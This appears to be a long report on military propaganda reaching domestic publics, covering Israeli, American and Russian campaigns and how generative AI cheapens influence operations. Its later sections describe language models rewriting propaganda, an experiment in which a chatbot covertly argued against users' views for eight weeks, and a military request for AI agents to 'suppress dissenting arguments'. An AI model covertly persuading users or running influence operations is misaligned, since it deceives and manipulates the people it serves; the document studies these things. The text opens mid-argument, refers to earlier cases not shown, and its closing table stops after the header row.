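In May 2021 Israel and Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, fought for eleven days. Shortly after midnight on 14 May the Israeli military tweeted in English that "air and ground troops are currently attacking in the Gaza Strip". A military spokesman told foreign reporters that troops had entered Gaza, and several large news organisations reported an invasion, but no troops had crossed the border. Israeli media then described the announcement as a ruse to drive Hamas fighters into tunnels that the air force was about to bomb. The military denied this and blamed an internal misunderstanding.

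If the Israeli reports were right, this was a deception aimed at Hamas that relied on news media repeating a false claim, and it also misled readers around the world. Unlike with the CIA's planted stories, reporters knew the source and repeated the claim because it came from an official spokesman. It may therefore have damaged the credibility of later, honest announcements more than an anonymous rumour would have.

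During the same fighting, the military also ran a covert campaign aimed at Israelis. The newspaper *Haaretz* revealed in March 2023 that the military spokesperson's unit had used fake social media accounts, which looked like those of ordinary citizens, to spread pictures of Israeli air strikes with the Hebrew hashtag "Gaza regrets". The unit wanted to convince Israelis, who had been seeing footage of Hamas rockets hitting their towns, that the army was hurting Gaza more. The military admitted to *Haaretz* that it had made limited use of such accounts, called this a mistake and said it had stopped. There is no reliable public estimate of how many Israelis saw the posts.

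The spokesperson's unit is allowed to address Israelis and could have published the same pictures under its own name. Only the use of fake accounts came from psychological warfare. The accounts made it seem that ordinary Israelis were spontaneously celebrating the strikes, misleading people about both who was speaking and what their fellow citizens thought.

The second case began on 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked southern Israel, when an anonymous Telegram channel appeared that later took the name "72 Virgins – Uncensored". Its posts, written in Hebrew for Israelis, showed graphic images and videos of dead Palestinians, mocked the dead and urged followers to share the material. *Haaretz* reported in December that the channel belonged to the military's influence department. The department conducts psychological warfare against enemies and foreign audiences, and its staff were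 not supposed to address Israelis. The channel had a little over 5,000 followers in a country of almost ten million, though they could forward its videos to many more people.

The military at first denied running the channel. In February 2024 it admitted that members of the department had run it, but said they had acted without authorisation. The operation redirected staff, methods and material together towards the home public. Because the channel was written in Hebrew for Israelis, their exposure to it was not accidental, whatever its operators' superiors knew.

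### The four countries compared

| Case | Intended audience | Kind of escape | How it came to light | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, pandemic plan | Canadians | Redirection, mostly planned | Soldiers and a reporter | Plan cancelled, two reviews |
| Canada, wolf letter | Soldiers on an exercise | Spillover | Alarmed residents | Training paused, two reviews |
| Britain, 77th Brigade | Not a messaging campaign | Redirection of audience research | Whistleblower and released files | Ministerial inquiry |
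| France, Facebook accounts | People in Africa | None documented in France | Facebook | Accounts removed |
| Israel, invasion tweet | Hamas, according to Israeli media | Replay, if deliberate | News media, within hours | Apology to reporters |
| Israel, "Gaza regrets" | Israelis | Redirection of a method | *Haaretz*, almost two years later | Admission of a mistake |
| Israel, "72 Virgins" | Israelis | Redirection of staff and methods | *Haaretz*, after two months | Denial, then admission |

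The redirection cases came to light mainly through insiders, journalists and freedom of information requests. Facebook found the French network, and American accounts in 2022, through signs that the accounts were connected. A platform cannot see that the person reading a public post is a soldier, and it would struggle to tell an anonymous channel run by an army from one run by an angry civilian. France therefore appears to have a better record at home than Canada partly because its operators were caught by a method suited to finding fake accounts abroad, while Canadian soldiers complained and Canada's access to information law forced the release of the documents.

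No soldier in any of the four countries is publicly known to have faced serious punishment for influencing or monitoring the home public. Canada's response was the most thorough, with a cancelled project and four reviews, but like the others it depended more on embarrassment than on law. In the United States, an officer who spent money on a similar plan might have been held accountable for breaking a statute.

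The Canadian and Israeli armed forces both blamed misconduct on people who lacked authority. Gosselin's inquiry showed that this explanation was incomplete in Canada, because the chief of the defence staff had himself signed the policy on which the planners relied. Israel has published no comparable inquiry into "72 Virgins", so outsiders cannot tell whether a few members of the influence department ignored their orders or whether, as in Ottawa, their superiors had given them reason to think that the home public was a permissible audience.

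## Fake accounts and vaccine propaganda from the United States and Russia, 2020 to 2024

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. As with the French accounts two years earlier, the companies gave outside researchers part of the data. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the activity as the most extensive case of covert pro-Western influence work on social media that open-source researchers had analysed so far.

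Twitter gave the researchers 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, posted between March 2012 and February 2022, and added 24 more accounts the day before publication. Roughly half of the original accounts had links to the Pentagon's older, openly sponsored news websites. The researchers focused on the covert accounts and sorted them into four regional groups containing 69 Twitter accounts. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The covert activity ran from 2017 to July 2022 and seemed to consist of several campaigns.

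The operators posed as local people or independent news outlets and wrote mostly in Russian, Persian, Arabic and Pashto. They praised American aid and criticised Iran, Russia and China. Some of their profile photos probably came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early form of generative AI that can produce realistic faces of people who do not exist. GANs at the time usually put the eyes in the same place in every picture. When the researchers laid one Afghan persona's photo over two GAN faces from elsewhere, the eyes lined up.

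### Clues to the sponsor

Accounts in three of the groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests that software scheduled the posts. Activity peaked between noon and 6 p.m. GMT, which is morning and early afternoon on the American east coast. The most revealing clue was a Twitter account with an Arabic name meaning "discoverer", which until May 2021 gave its location as Florida and said it belonged to US Central Command. It later used a generated face and claimed to be "always in the service of Iraqis and Arabs".

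Neither company publicly named a sponsor that August. DiResta and Perrino (2022) explained in *U.S. Influence Operations* that the researchers could not firmly connect the covert accounts to the openly military ones, although the covert accounts often linked to the military's websites. In November, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military", almost the same wording Facebook had used about the French. Meta also said it had removed some of the network's Covid-19 posts as misinformation, but this disclosure drew little attention at the time.

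### A very small audience

The average tweet from the covert accounts received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most popular accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military. Two Facebook videos reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a television clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

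The researchers also mapped 13,946 closely connected Twitter users who followed the covert accounts. About 45 per cent belonged to Iranian communities, 21 per cent to Arabic-speaking ones and 11 per cent to a group centred on Afghanistan. None of the main communities was American, though the researchers could not classify a fifth of the users. This is reasonable evidence against a large American following, but it does not cover people who saw posts without following the accounts. Unexpectedly, Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, embedded one of the network's Instagram posts in an article. The post came from Dariche News, a sham Persian outlet.

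DiResta and Perrino concluded that the "meager benefits" were not worth the risk to American credibility. Likes and retweets do not measure persuasion, since people can read a post without reacting. But operators who attract so few readers are unlikely to change many minds, and these operators gave Russia and China a true accusation to make against the United States.

### The Pentagon's review

In September 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its clandestine online operations. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed the review but did not confirm that the accounts belonged to the military, according to Malay Mail (2022). Ryder defended giving adversaries "not truthful information" when the law allowed it, and cited Second World War deception operations. The comparison is weak because those operations mainly tried to mislead enemy commanders, whereas the accounts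 in *Unheard Voice* mostly addressed civilians.

The review had begun well before the *Post* reported it. A senior defence official later told Reuters that complaints from the White House and Facebook had prompted an internal inquiry in late 2021, and that the inquiry intensified after the researchers published. The official said investigators had found political and social messages "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military purpose. They had also found a campaign against Chinese vaccines, which did not become public until June 2024.

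The Pentagon's auditors criticised General Dynamics IT, the main contractor, for doing too little to hide the origin of the accounts, and criticised military leaders for failing to control their contractors. Afterwards, the Pentagon withdrew parts of a 2019 order that had let commanders bypass ambassadors, and restricted "broad population messaging". In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing influence services.

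### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters reconstructed the campaign from documents, account data and interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and contractors. The main source for what follows is *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), their investigation as carried by the Philippine news site Interaksyon.

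In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. China also offered poorer countries masks and, later, vaccines, while the United States put its own population first. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines asked China for early access to its vaccine and said in the same speech that he would not challenge Beijing in the South China Sea. American commanders feared losing the Philippines as an ally. One senior officer told Reuters that "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's" vaccines.

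General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington to respond. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their opposition might have stopped the campaign in earlier years, but in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia. Congress also made approval easier that year by passing new rules for clandestine operations.

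Reuters did not identify the official who gave final approval. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* states that Trump's defence secretary, Mark Esper, "signed off on it", but the evidence does not establish this, because Esper's order predated the pandemic and made such campaigns possible in general.

Soldiers and contractors at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, began the work in spring 2020. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and used the slogan "#Chinaangvirus", Tagalog for "China is the virus". One post read, "From China – PPE, Face Mask, Vaccine: FAKE. But the Coronavirus is real."

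US Central Command ran its own version in the Middle East and Central Asia, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where it tried to persuade Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden. Sinovac, which made the Chinese vaccine used in the Philippines, said its product contained no pork, and many Islamic authorities considered vaccines permissible even if they contained pork gelatin. An internal inquiry at X used network addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. These records are stronger evidence than the resemblance Reuters relied on for the Philippine accounts, though X also judged those accounts to be part of a coordinated campaign and removed them.

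### Facebook's warnings and a slow end

In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. They complained that the accounts broke Facebook's rules and were spreading misinformation about Covid-19. The military replied that it used many of them for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop the Covid-19 propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed online.

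The propaganda was still running when President Biden took office in January 2021. Soon afterward, Facebook took its complaint to the National Security Council, which ordered the military that spring to stop all messages against vaccines. Reuters found anti-vaccine posts from as late as April and other deceptive posts about Covid-19 from that summer. The Pentagon later said the operation ended in August 2021. Facebook's staff had detected it about a year earlier, but for months they discussed it only with the US government, which was running it, and Filipinos who saw the posts had no warning.

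### What the Pentagon told the Philippines

A Pentagon spokeswoman said in a statement quoted in the Reuters investigation of 14 June 2024 that the military used social media to counter "malign influence attacks" and that China had started a "disinformation campaign" falsely blaming the United States for the spread of the virus. The Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee held a hearing on 25 June. That day a foreign ministry official said the Philippines was still seeking clarification from the Pentagon, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024).

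The United States replied in a document of the same date, which neither government has released. Duterte's former spokesman, Harry Roque, described it on a podcast, and Reuters then reviewed it. Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's admission that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac". The Pentagon also conceded "some missteps", called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said it had greatly improved its oversight since 2022.

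The Pentagon admitted less in public. Its spokesman Pete Nguyen acknowledged that it had distributed content about Sinovac's safety and efficacy, but said an initial review had found that the military was "not responsible" for the posts Reuters had quoted about the Philippines. He would not say whether contractors or other partners had handled the accounts behind those posts, so the denial may cover only military personnel. There is no longer serious doubt that the campaign existed, but the Pentagon has not accepted that the 300 accounts were part of it.

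### Did it reduce vaccination?

Filipinos were the target audience, so their exposure was not spillover, but the campaign put an ally's public health at risk. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," one of the officers involved told Reuters. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines from March 2021 until early 2022. The World Health Organization approved it, although it proved less effective than the leading American vaccines. Filipinos who came to distrust it then often had no ready alternative, so if the campaign succeeded, it would almost certainly leave some people unprotected for longer.

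By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and almost 24,000 had died. The Diplomat (2024) put confirmed deaths at 66,864 three years later, so well over half occurred after June 2021. Even a few months' delay in vaccination could have been fatal for some people. These figures don't measure how many people delayed vaccination or died because of the American posts.

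Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they led to deaths. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. *Unheard Voice* found low engagement, but it covered the Middle East and Central Asia, so its finding may not apply to the Philippines. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based website on Southeast Asian affairs, argued that the campaign "likely exacerbated" the country's difficulties. This is plausible, but Fulcrum did not measure the campaign's effect.

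Filipinos distrusted Chinese vaccines. *Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines* reports an online survey of nearly 7,200 people in January 2021, weeks before the first injections. About 85 per cent lacked confidence in a Chinese vaccine, while 83 per cent had confidence in an American or European one. The survey was open to anyone online, and three-quarters of the answers came from Manila and the surrounding regions, so it may not represent the country. It also took place months after the American campaign began, so it cannot show how much people trusted the vaccines beforehand. About two-thirds of respondents also distrusted Russia's vaccine, but the campaign disparaged vaccines from other rivals too, so Russia's vaccine is not a clean comparison.

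Filipinos already had reasons to distrust vaccines. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine. The following year its maker, Sanofi, disclosed that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the disease. According to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, general vaccination rates then plummeted and outbreaks of measles and polio followed, though confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020. Many Filipinos also distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. *Achieving herd immunity against COVID‐19 in the Philippines* attributes low uptake to unequal access to vaccines as well as to hesitancy and preferences between brands.

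Comparisons with other countries do little to isolate the campaign's effect. *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and confidence in the Philippines and Malaysia* found that 56.6 per cent of Filipino respondents were hesitant, against 22.9 per cent of Malaysians. Social media use predicted hesitancy among the Malaysians, but the researchers did not list it as a predictor among Filipinos. This counts against explanations that rely mainly on tweets, though a survey taken at one time cannot rule out an earlier influence. In *COVID-19 vaccination implementation in six lower- and middle-income countries*, officials from the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan, both targets of the American campaign, reported that mistrust of particular brands had limited their use of scarce supplies. This mistrust could have come from the campaign or from ordinary doubts about less effective vaccines.

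Researchers can estimate such effects if they have the right data. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) measured exposure to antivaccine tweets in different US counties. It added groups for vaccinated and vaccine-hesitant people to a standard epidemic model, which tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Fitting the model to county data lets the researchers estimate how many people became hesitant because of the tweets and how many infections followed. A similar study of the Philippines would need local vaccination records, the full list of military accounts, and the number of people in each province who saw their posts. X and the Pentagon hold most of the data on the accounts and who saw their posts.

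No published study appears to have estimated the campaign's effect on Philippine vaccination or how many Americans saw the posts. Reuters found no evidence that the operation targeted Americans, but Filipino Americans could have read the Tagalog posts. American health experts worried that doubts about one vaccine could turn into doubts about all vaccines. If that happened, the campaign could have made Filipinos less willing to accept the American vaccines that arrived later.

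### Russia's attacks on Western vaccines

That kind of spread is central to the usual account of what happened in Russia. The Russian government registered its vaccine, Sputnik V, in August 2020, before the large trial needed to show that it worked. It then promoted the vaccine abroad while its media cast doubt on competitors. In April 2021 the European Union's diplomatic service accused Russian state media and Sputnik V's official Twitter account of trying to undermine trust in the European Medicines Agency, which approves vaccines for the EU.

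In July 2021 Facebook removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts linked to Fazze, a marketing firm that operated mainly from Russia. In late 2020 the network had posted memes, aimed mostly at India and Latin America, claiming that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The firm later offered to pay European influencers to claim that Pfizer's vaccine was unusually deadly. Facebook did not establish who had hired Fazze, so this may not have been a state operation.

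In *This is what a war does*, an interview study of childhood vaccination in Ukraine, one informant described years of Russian influence on the subject of vaccines. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, the informant said, the same self-described experts and activists who had opposed vaccines tried to disrupt Ukraine's military mobilisation. This is one person's account, but it suggests that opposing vaccines was sometimes a way to build an audience for other purposes.

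In February 2021 the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, found that 62 per cent of Russians did not want Sputnik V, up from 58 per cent in December. By late October only about a third of the population was fully vaccinated, and the official death toll exceeded 1,000 a day. Some Western commentators concluded that Russia's propaganda against foreign vaccines had backfired by making Russians afraid of their own.

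The timing makes propaganda a poor explanation for most of the refusal. In a 2016 study of 67 countries, Heidi Larson and colleagues found that more than a quarter of Russians disagreed that vaccines were safe, roughly twice the average. Refusal of Sputnik V was already high in December 2020, when mass vaccination was just beginning. Russians who declined it commonly told Levada that they feared side effects or wanted to wait for the trials to finish, which the government had not done before approving the vaccine. President Putin waited until March 2021 to be vaccinated, and did it off camera.

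Distrust of the state also explains Russians' refusal of Sputnik V more simply than the backfire account does, since people who distrusted the authorities had reason to refuse a vaccine that the authorities were promoting. Russian officials and state television praised Sputnik V while criticising its Western competitors, so a viewer who believed them should have wanted the Russian vaccine more. The backfire account is right only if many viewers accepted the warnings about foreign vaccines but ignored the praise for their own. Some may have done this, since a frightening story about injections can be more memorable than an official's reassurance.

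Levada also found that 64 per cent of Russians believed the coronavirus was a man-made biological weapon. Russian media had long accused the United States of running secret biological weapons laboratories, which may have encouraged this belief. But this finding is inconclusive too, because someone who thinks an enemy has released a weapon could be more eager for protection.

Much of the Russian material was also intended for Russians rather than spillover from foreign campaigns. State television discussed the dangers of Western vaccines in Russian while other outlets addressed foreigners. A national refusal rate cannot separate the effect of these broadcasts from the distrust many viewers already had. A proper test of the backfire account would follow the same people through the winter of 2020–21, recording what they watched, how much they already distrusted the government and whether they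 were later vaccinated.

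## Cheap generated content and the limits of containment, 2022 to 2026

The American campaign against Chinese vaccines needed people who could write convincing posts in Tagalog and other foreign languages. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce such posts in seconds. This matters for containment because a small staff's limited output, in a few languages, was once enough to keep much propaganda from reaching other audiences.

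### The costs that have fallen

Influence operations used to need many people to write their material. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts around the 2016 American election, had a team of 400 and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person, though the staff presumably also spent time running the agency's 470 pages, accounts and groups. A language model can write as much in an afternoon, and it doesn't have to be a leading company's model. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the researcher Kobi Hackenburg explained that developers can tune very small, freely available models to persuade as well as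 the largest ones. A sponsor can run a small model on its own computers, where no AI company can monitor its use. Cheaper writing means more items, and so more chances that one will reach an unintended audience.

Cheap translation probably weakens containment more, because language used to separate one public from another. Few people in Ohio could have read a leaflet in Pashto. Now a sponsor can publish every message in a dozen languages, and a reader in Ohio can translate a Pashto text with a click. The choice of Pashto still counts under the intent test, but it no longer stops other people from reading the message. Editors can also lift a story from a foreign newspaper without paying a translator, which makes replay easier.

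For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. Many had expected a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of candidates) but saw relatively few. According to the study, AI was most useful for moving a message between languages and formats and for avoiding detection. Some operators used it to reword one message many times so that the copies looked like different people's opinions. A commander who wanted to withdraw a message that had spread beyond its intended audience would then have to find every paraphrase as well as the original. Images are also cheap to generate, and many need no translation.

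Fake personas have become easier to maintain. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that older bots were repetitive and bad at conversation, while human operators were slow and expensive. An AI agent can give an account a consistent history and answer anyone who writes to it. If an American who happens to see a post replies to a persona built for Iraqis, the agent may well respond and start a conversation.

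Testing has also become cheaper. An operator who can try a hundred versions of a post and keep the most shared will select for spillover far more effectively than one who can try only two. Counting only the reactions of people in Manila might instead favour posts about local matters that don't interest people elsewhere.

### The costs that remain

A sponsor still has to put content in front of people, which often costs more than generating it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

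Accounts are part of this expense, though a small part in some countries. Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. At the American price, 10,000 verifications would cost about $2,600. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 per cent with another.

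Telegram and WhatsApp tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. Facebook accounts don't show their origin in this way, so price does little to confine them to one country. An operator can register one in Russia and use it to post about American politics.

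Buying fake engagement gives unreliable results. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Latvia, paid for fake comments on advertisements and counted how many arrived. After 72 hours, they had received 340 per cent of the expected number on Instagram, about a quarter on X, about a fifth on YouTube and none on TikTok.

Trust is harder to get than text, because an unknown website has no reputation, however well written it is. A newspaper or politician who repeats its story supplies both an audience and a reputation for free, so sponsors who can produce text cheaply but find distribution expensive have a strong reason to get others to repeat their stories. When a newspaper does so, the sponsors lose control over who sees the story, because they can't choose where the newspaper's readers live.

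Researchers disagree about the quality of AI-generated material. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika study of nine influence operations, found that AI had made such operations faster and larger but that the content remained poor. All nine used AI for images, video, text or translation, and some were linked to Russia and China. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* presents Russian and Chinese operators as increasingly skilled at standing out from low-quality AI content. The company was promoting its report and detection method, so its conclusion needs more caution, but the two accounts may also describe different periods. Poor quality helps somewhat with containment, because people seldom share a video with an unconvincing synthetic newsreader, except perhaps to mock it.

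### A Russia-linked website before and after AI

The best evidence of how AI affects a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russia-linked network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, or more than 90 a day. They collected the articles before the BBC exposed the site that December.

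Until 20 September the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. After that date it reworded articles published elsewhere the same day but kept their facts, quotations and pictures. The operators had begun using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a remark that an article took a "cynical tone" towards the American government and NATO. Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators were apparently also using AI to choose what to publish.

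Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the busier part of the period before AI as their baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that other changes inside the operation contributed to the increase. Copying an article already took almost no effort, which is some reason to suspect that they did. AI may have saved more effort in choosing articles, or the operators may have decided to expand.

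The range of topics also widened. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each article's mix of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy, which is low when one topic dominates and higher when an article mixes several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site published more about crime and guns, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. It could now draw on mainstream articles that lacked the slant it wanted, because the language model could add it.

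To test persuasion, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Each participant read an article, then rated how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the level among people who had not read them. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared AI text with real covert propaganda. According to the summary by Bengio and colleagues, agreement rose by 21.2 percentage points for AI text and 23 for the originals.

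DC Weekly was written for Americans, so their exposure to it was not spillover. But the operators used AI to translate articles from Russian state media into English, which made them readable to Americans with little extra work. The study measured production and the reactions of people paid to read, and did not establish how many Americans found the site on their own. The site's best-known success, a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and some members of Congress repeated it. The operators had crafted that story carefully, while the rewritten news around it served mainly to make the site look real.

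### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Newer experiments test conversations, in which AI can answer a person's particular objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. They found that the techniques that made models more persuasive worked by getting them to give more information, but also made them less accurate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report another study from that year, in which conversations of about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

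*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) reported a harder test. It compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

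AI was more persuasive than the human debaters largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An army that wanted the most persuasive agent would therefore be tempted to buy one whose output is especially time-consuming to check.

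The effects extended to behaviour. Participants who could give away part of a £1 bonus donated almost 15 pence more to Save the Children after talking to AI than after talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But among participants whom the researchers questioned again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any difference in donations after about four and a half months.

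All these experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some of the other voters had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

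The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of 21 percentage points and one point, and the one-point shift could easily have been chance. Four in ten people in the quiet group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Even among people who did receive the arguments, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Users in the quiet group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

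The researchers deliberately restrained their chatbot, and participants knew they were in a study, so a determined company or state might do better. Someone running a fake social media account can also raise any subject. But nobody has to reply, and few strangers agree to talk politics for a quarter of an hour, as the participants in the laboratory did.

### What the American military asked for

US Special Operations Command, whose forces include PSYOP troops, listed AI agents among the technologies it hoped to buy within five to seven years. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), an article for The Intercept, quotes the command's request for "agentic AI" or teams of language-model agents, each with its own job, that would let the command run larger influence operations. The command said the online world moves too fast for its personnel to engage an audience adequately. It wanted to "control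 narratives and influence audiences in real time" and to "suppress dissenting arguments". The document is a wish list and does not show that the command bought or used such a system.

The command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the Pentagon's rules for AI require "human oversight and decision-making" and that its online operations "do not target the American public". The second assurance again relies on the intent test and does not cover accidental exposure. Human oversight is hard to reconcile with the request, since the command wanted agents because people are too slow. Oversight could mean that an officer reads every message, or that an officer approves a campaign once and lets the agents write whatever fits it. Only reading every message would reliably catch one that was likely to reach Americans, and it would give up most of the speed.

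The research organisation RAND advised the Pentagon on such purchases in 2025, after interviewing experts and holding a workshop. *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* favours buying the tools but describes a shortage of money and poor coordination. RAND found that units were buying tools piecemeal, and that users lacked training and clear legal authorities. It recommended that the Pentagon buy widely useful tools centrally, leave specialised ones to individual units, and write guidelines for using generated material in influence work.

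RAND's researchers mentioned the information operations advisor's duty to limit Americans' exposure to material meant for foreigners, but none of their recommendations deals specifically with it. That is understandable in advice about purchasing, but it is a missed opportunity, because the easiest time to require a tool that records where its audience lives is when buying it. Their finding about unclear authorities is also worrying for containment, because an operator who isn't sure what the rules allow is poorly placed to set limits for an agent.

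### GoLaxy

Documents that reached researchers at Vanderbilt University describe a more ambitious system at GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose work aligns closely with its government's interests. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, GoLaxy analysed social media profiles and created personas that could adapt their messages to particular audiences. It allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. The documents also refer to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

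GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which Vanderbilt had not released. The tools reportedly included the Chinese company DeepSeek's open reasoning model, which came out in January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted. Any personas GoLaxy used in that election must have relied on something else, so the documents may mix past work with newer capabilities or with promises to customers. A profile of a senator is also not evidence that GoLaxy tried to influence that senator. If the documents are genuine, they show a company preparing to choose its audience one person at a time, which could make propaganda both more effective and easier to contain.

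### How volume changes the odds of escape

Suppose each item has a chance *p* of escaping its target audience. The chance that it stays put is 1 − *p*. If the items escape or stay put independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them stay put is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.001. With 100 items, the chance of at least one escape is about 10 per cent. If output grows by a factor of 2.4, as DC Weekly's did, the chance rises to about 21 per cent. With 10,000 items it is over 99.9 per cent, and the sponsor should expect about ten escapes. To bring the chance back to 10 per cent at that volume, the sponsor would have to make each item a hundred times less likely to escape.

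Independence is a strong assumption because items in one campaign share accounts, subjects and followers, so if one escapes, others often will too. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 items escape together or none do. The chance of any escape is then one in a thousand, regardless of the number of items. Real campaigns probably fall between independence and this extreme, with fewer separate escapes than the formula predicts, each involving more items.

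The formula also counts an item that one American glimpses the same as one that a national newspaper reprints. An escaped item that nobody reads does little harm, though it may still enter a chatbot's training data. A better measure of harm would multiply the expected number of escapes by the average number of readers per escaped item. If a hundred times as many posts share the same small amount of attention, total exposure hardly changes.

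Human review has a similar problem. Five reviewers who each work eight hours a day and need six minutes to check an item properly could together check 400 items a day. Suppose a check cuts an item's chance of escape from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

| Items a day | Share five reviewers can check | Chance of an escape, no review | Chance, five reviewers | Chance, every item reviewed |
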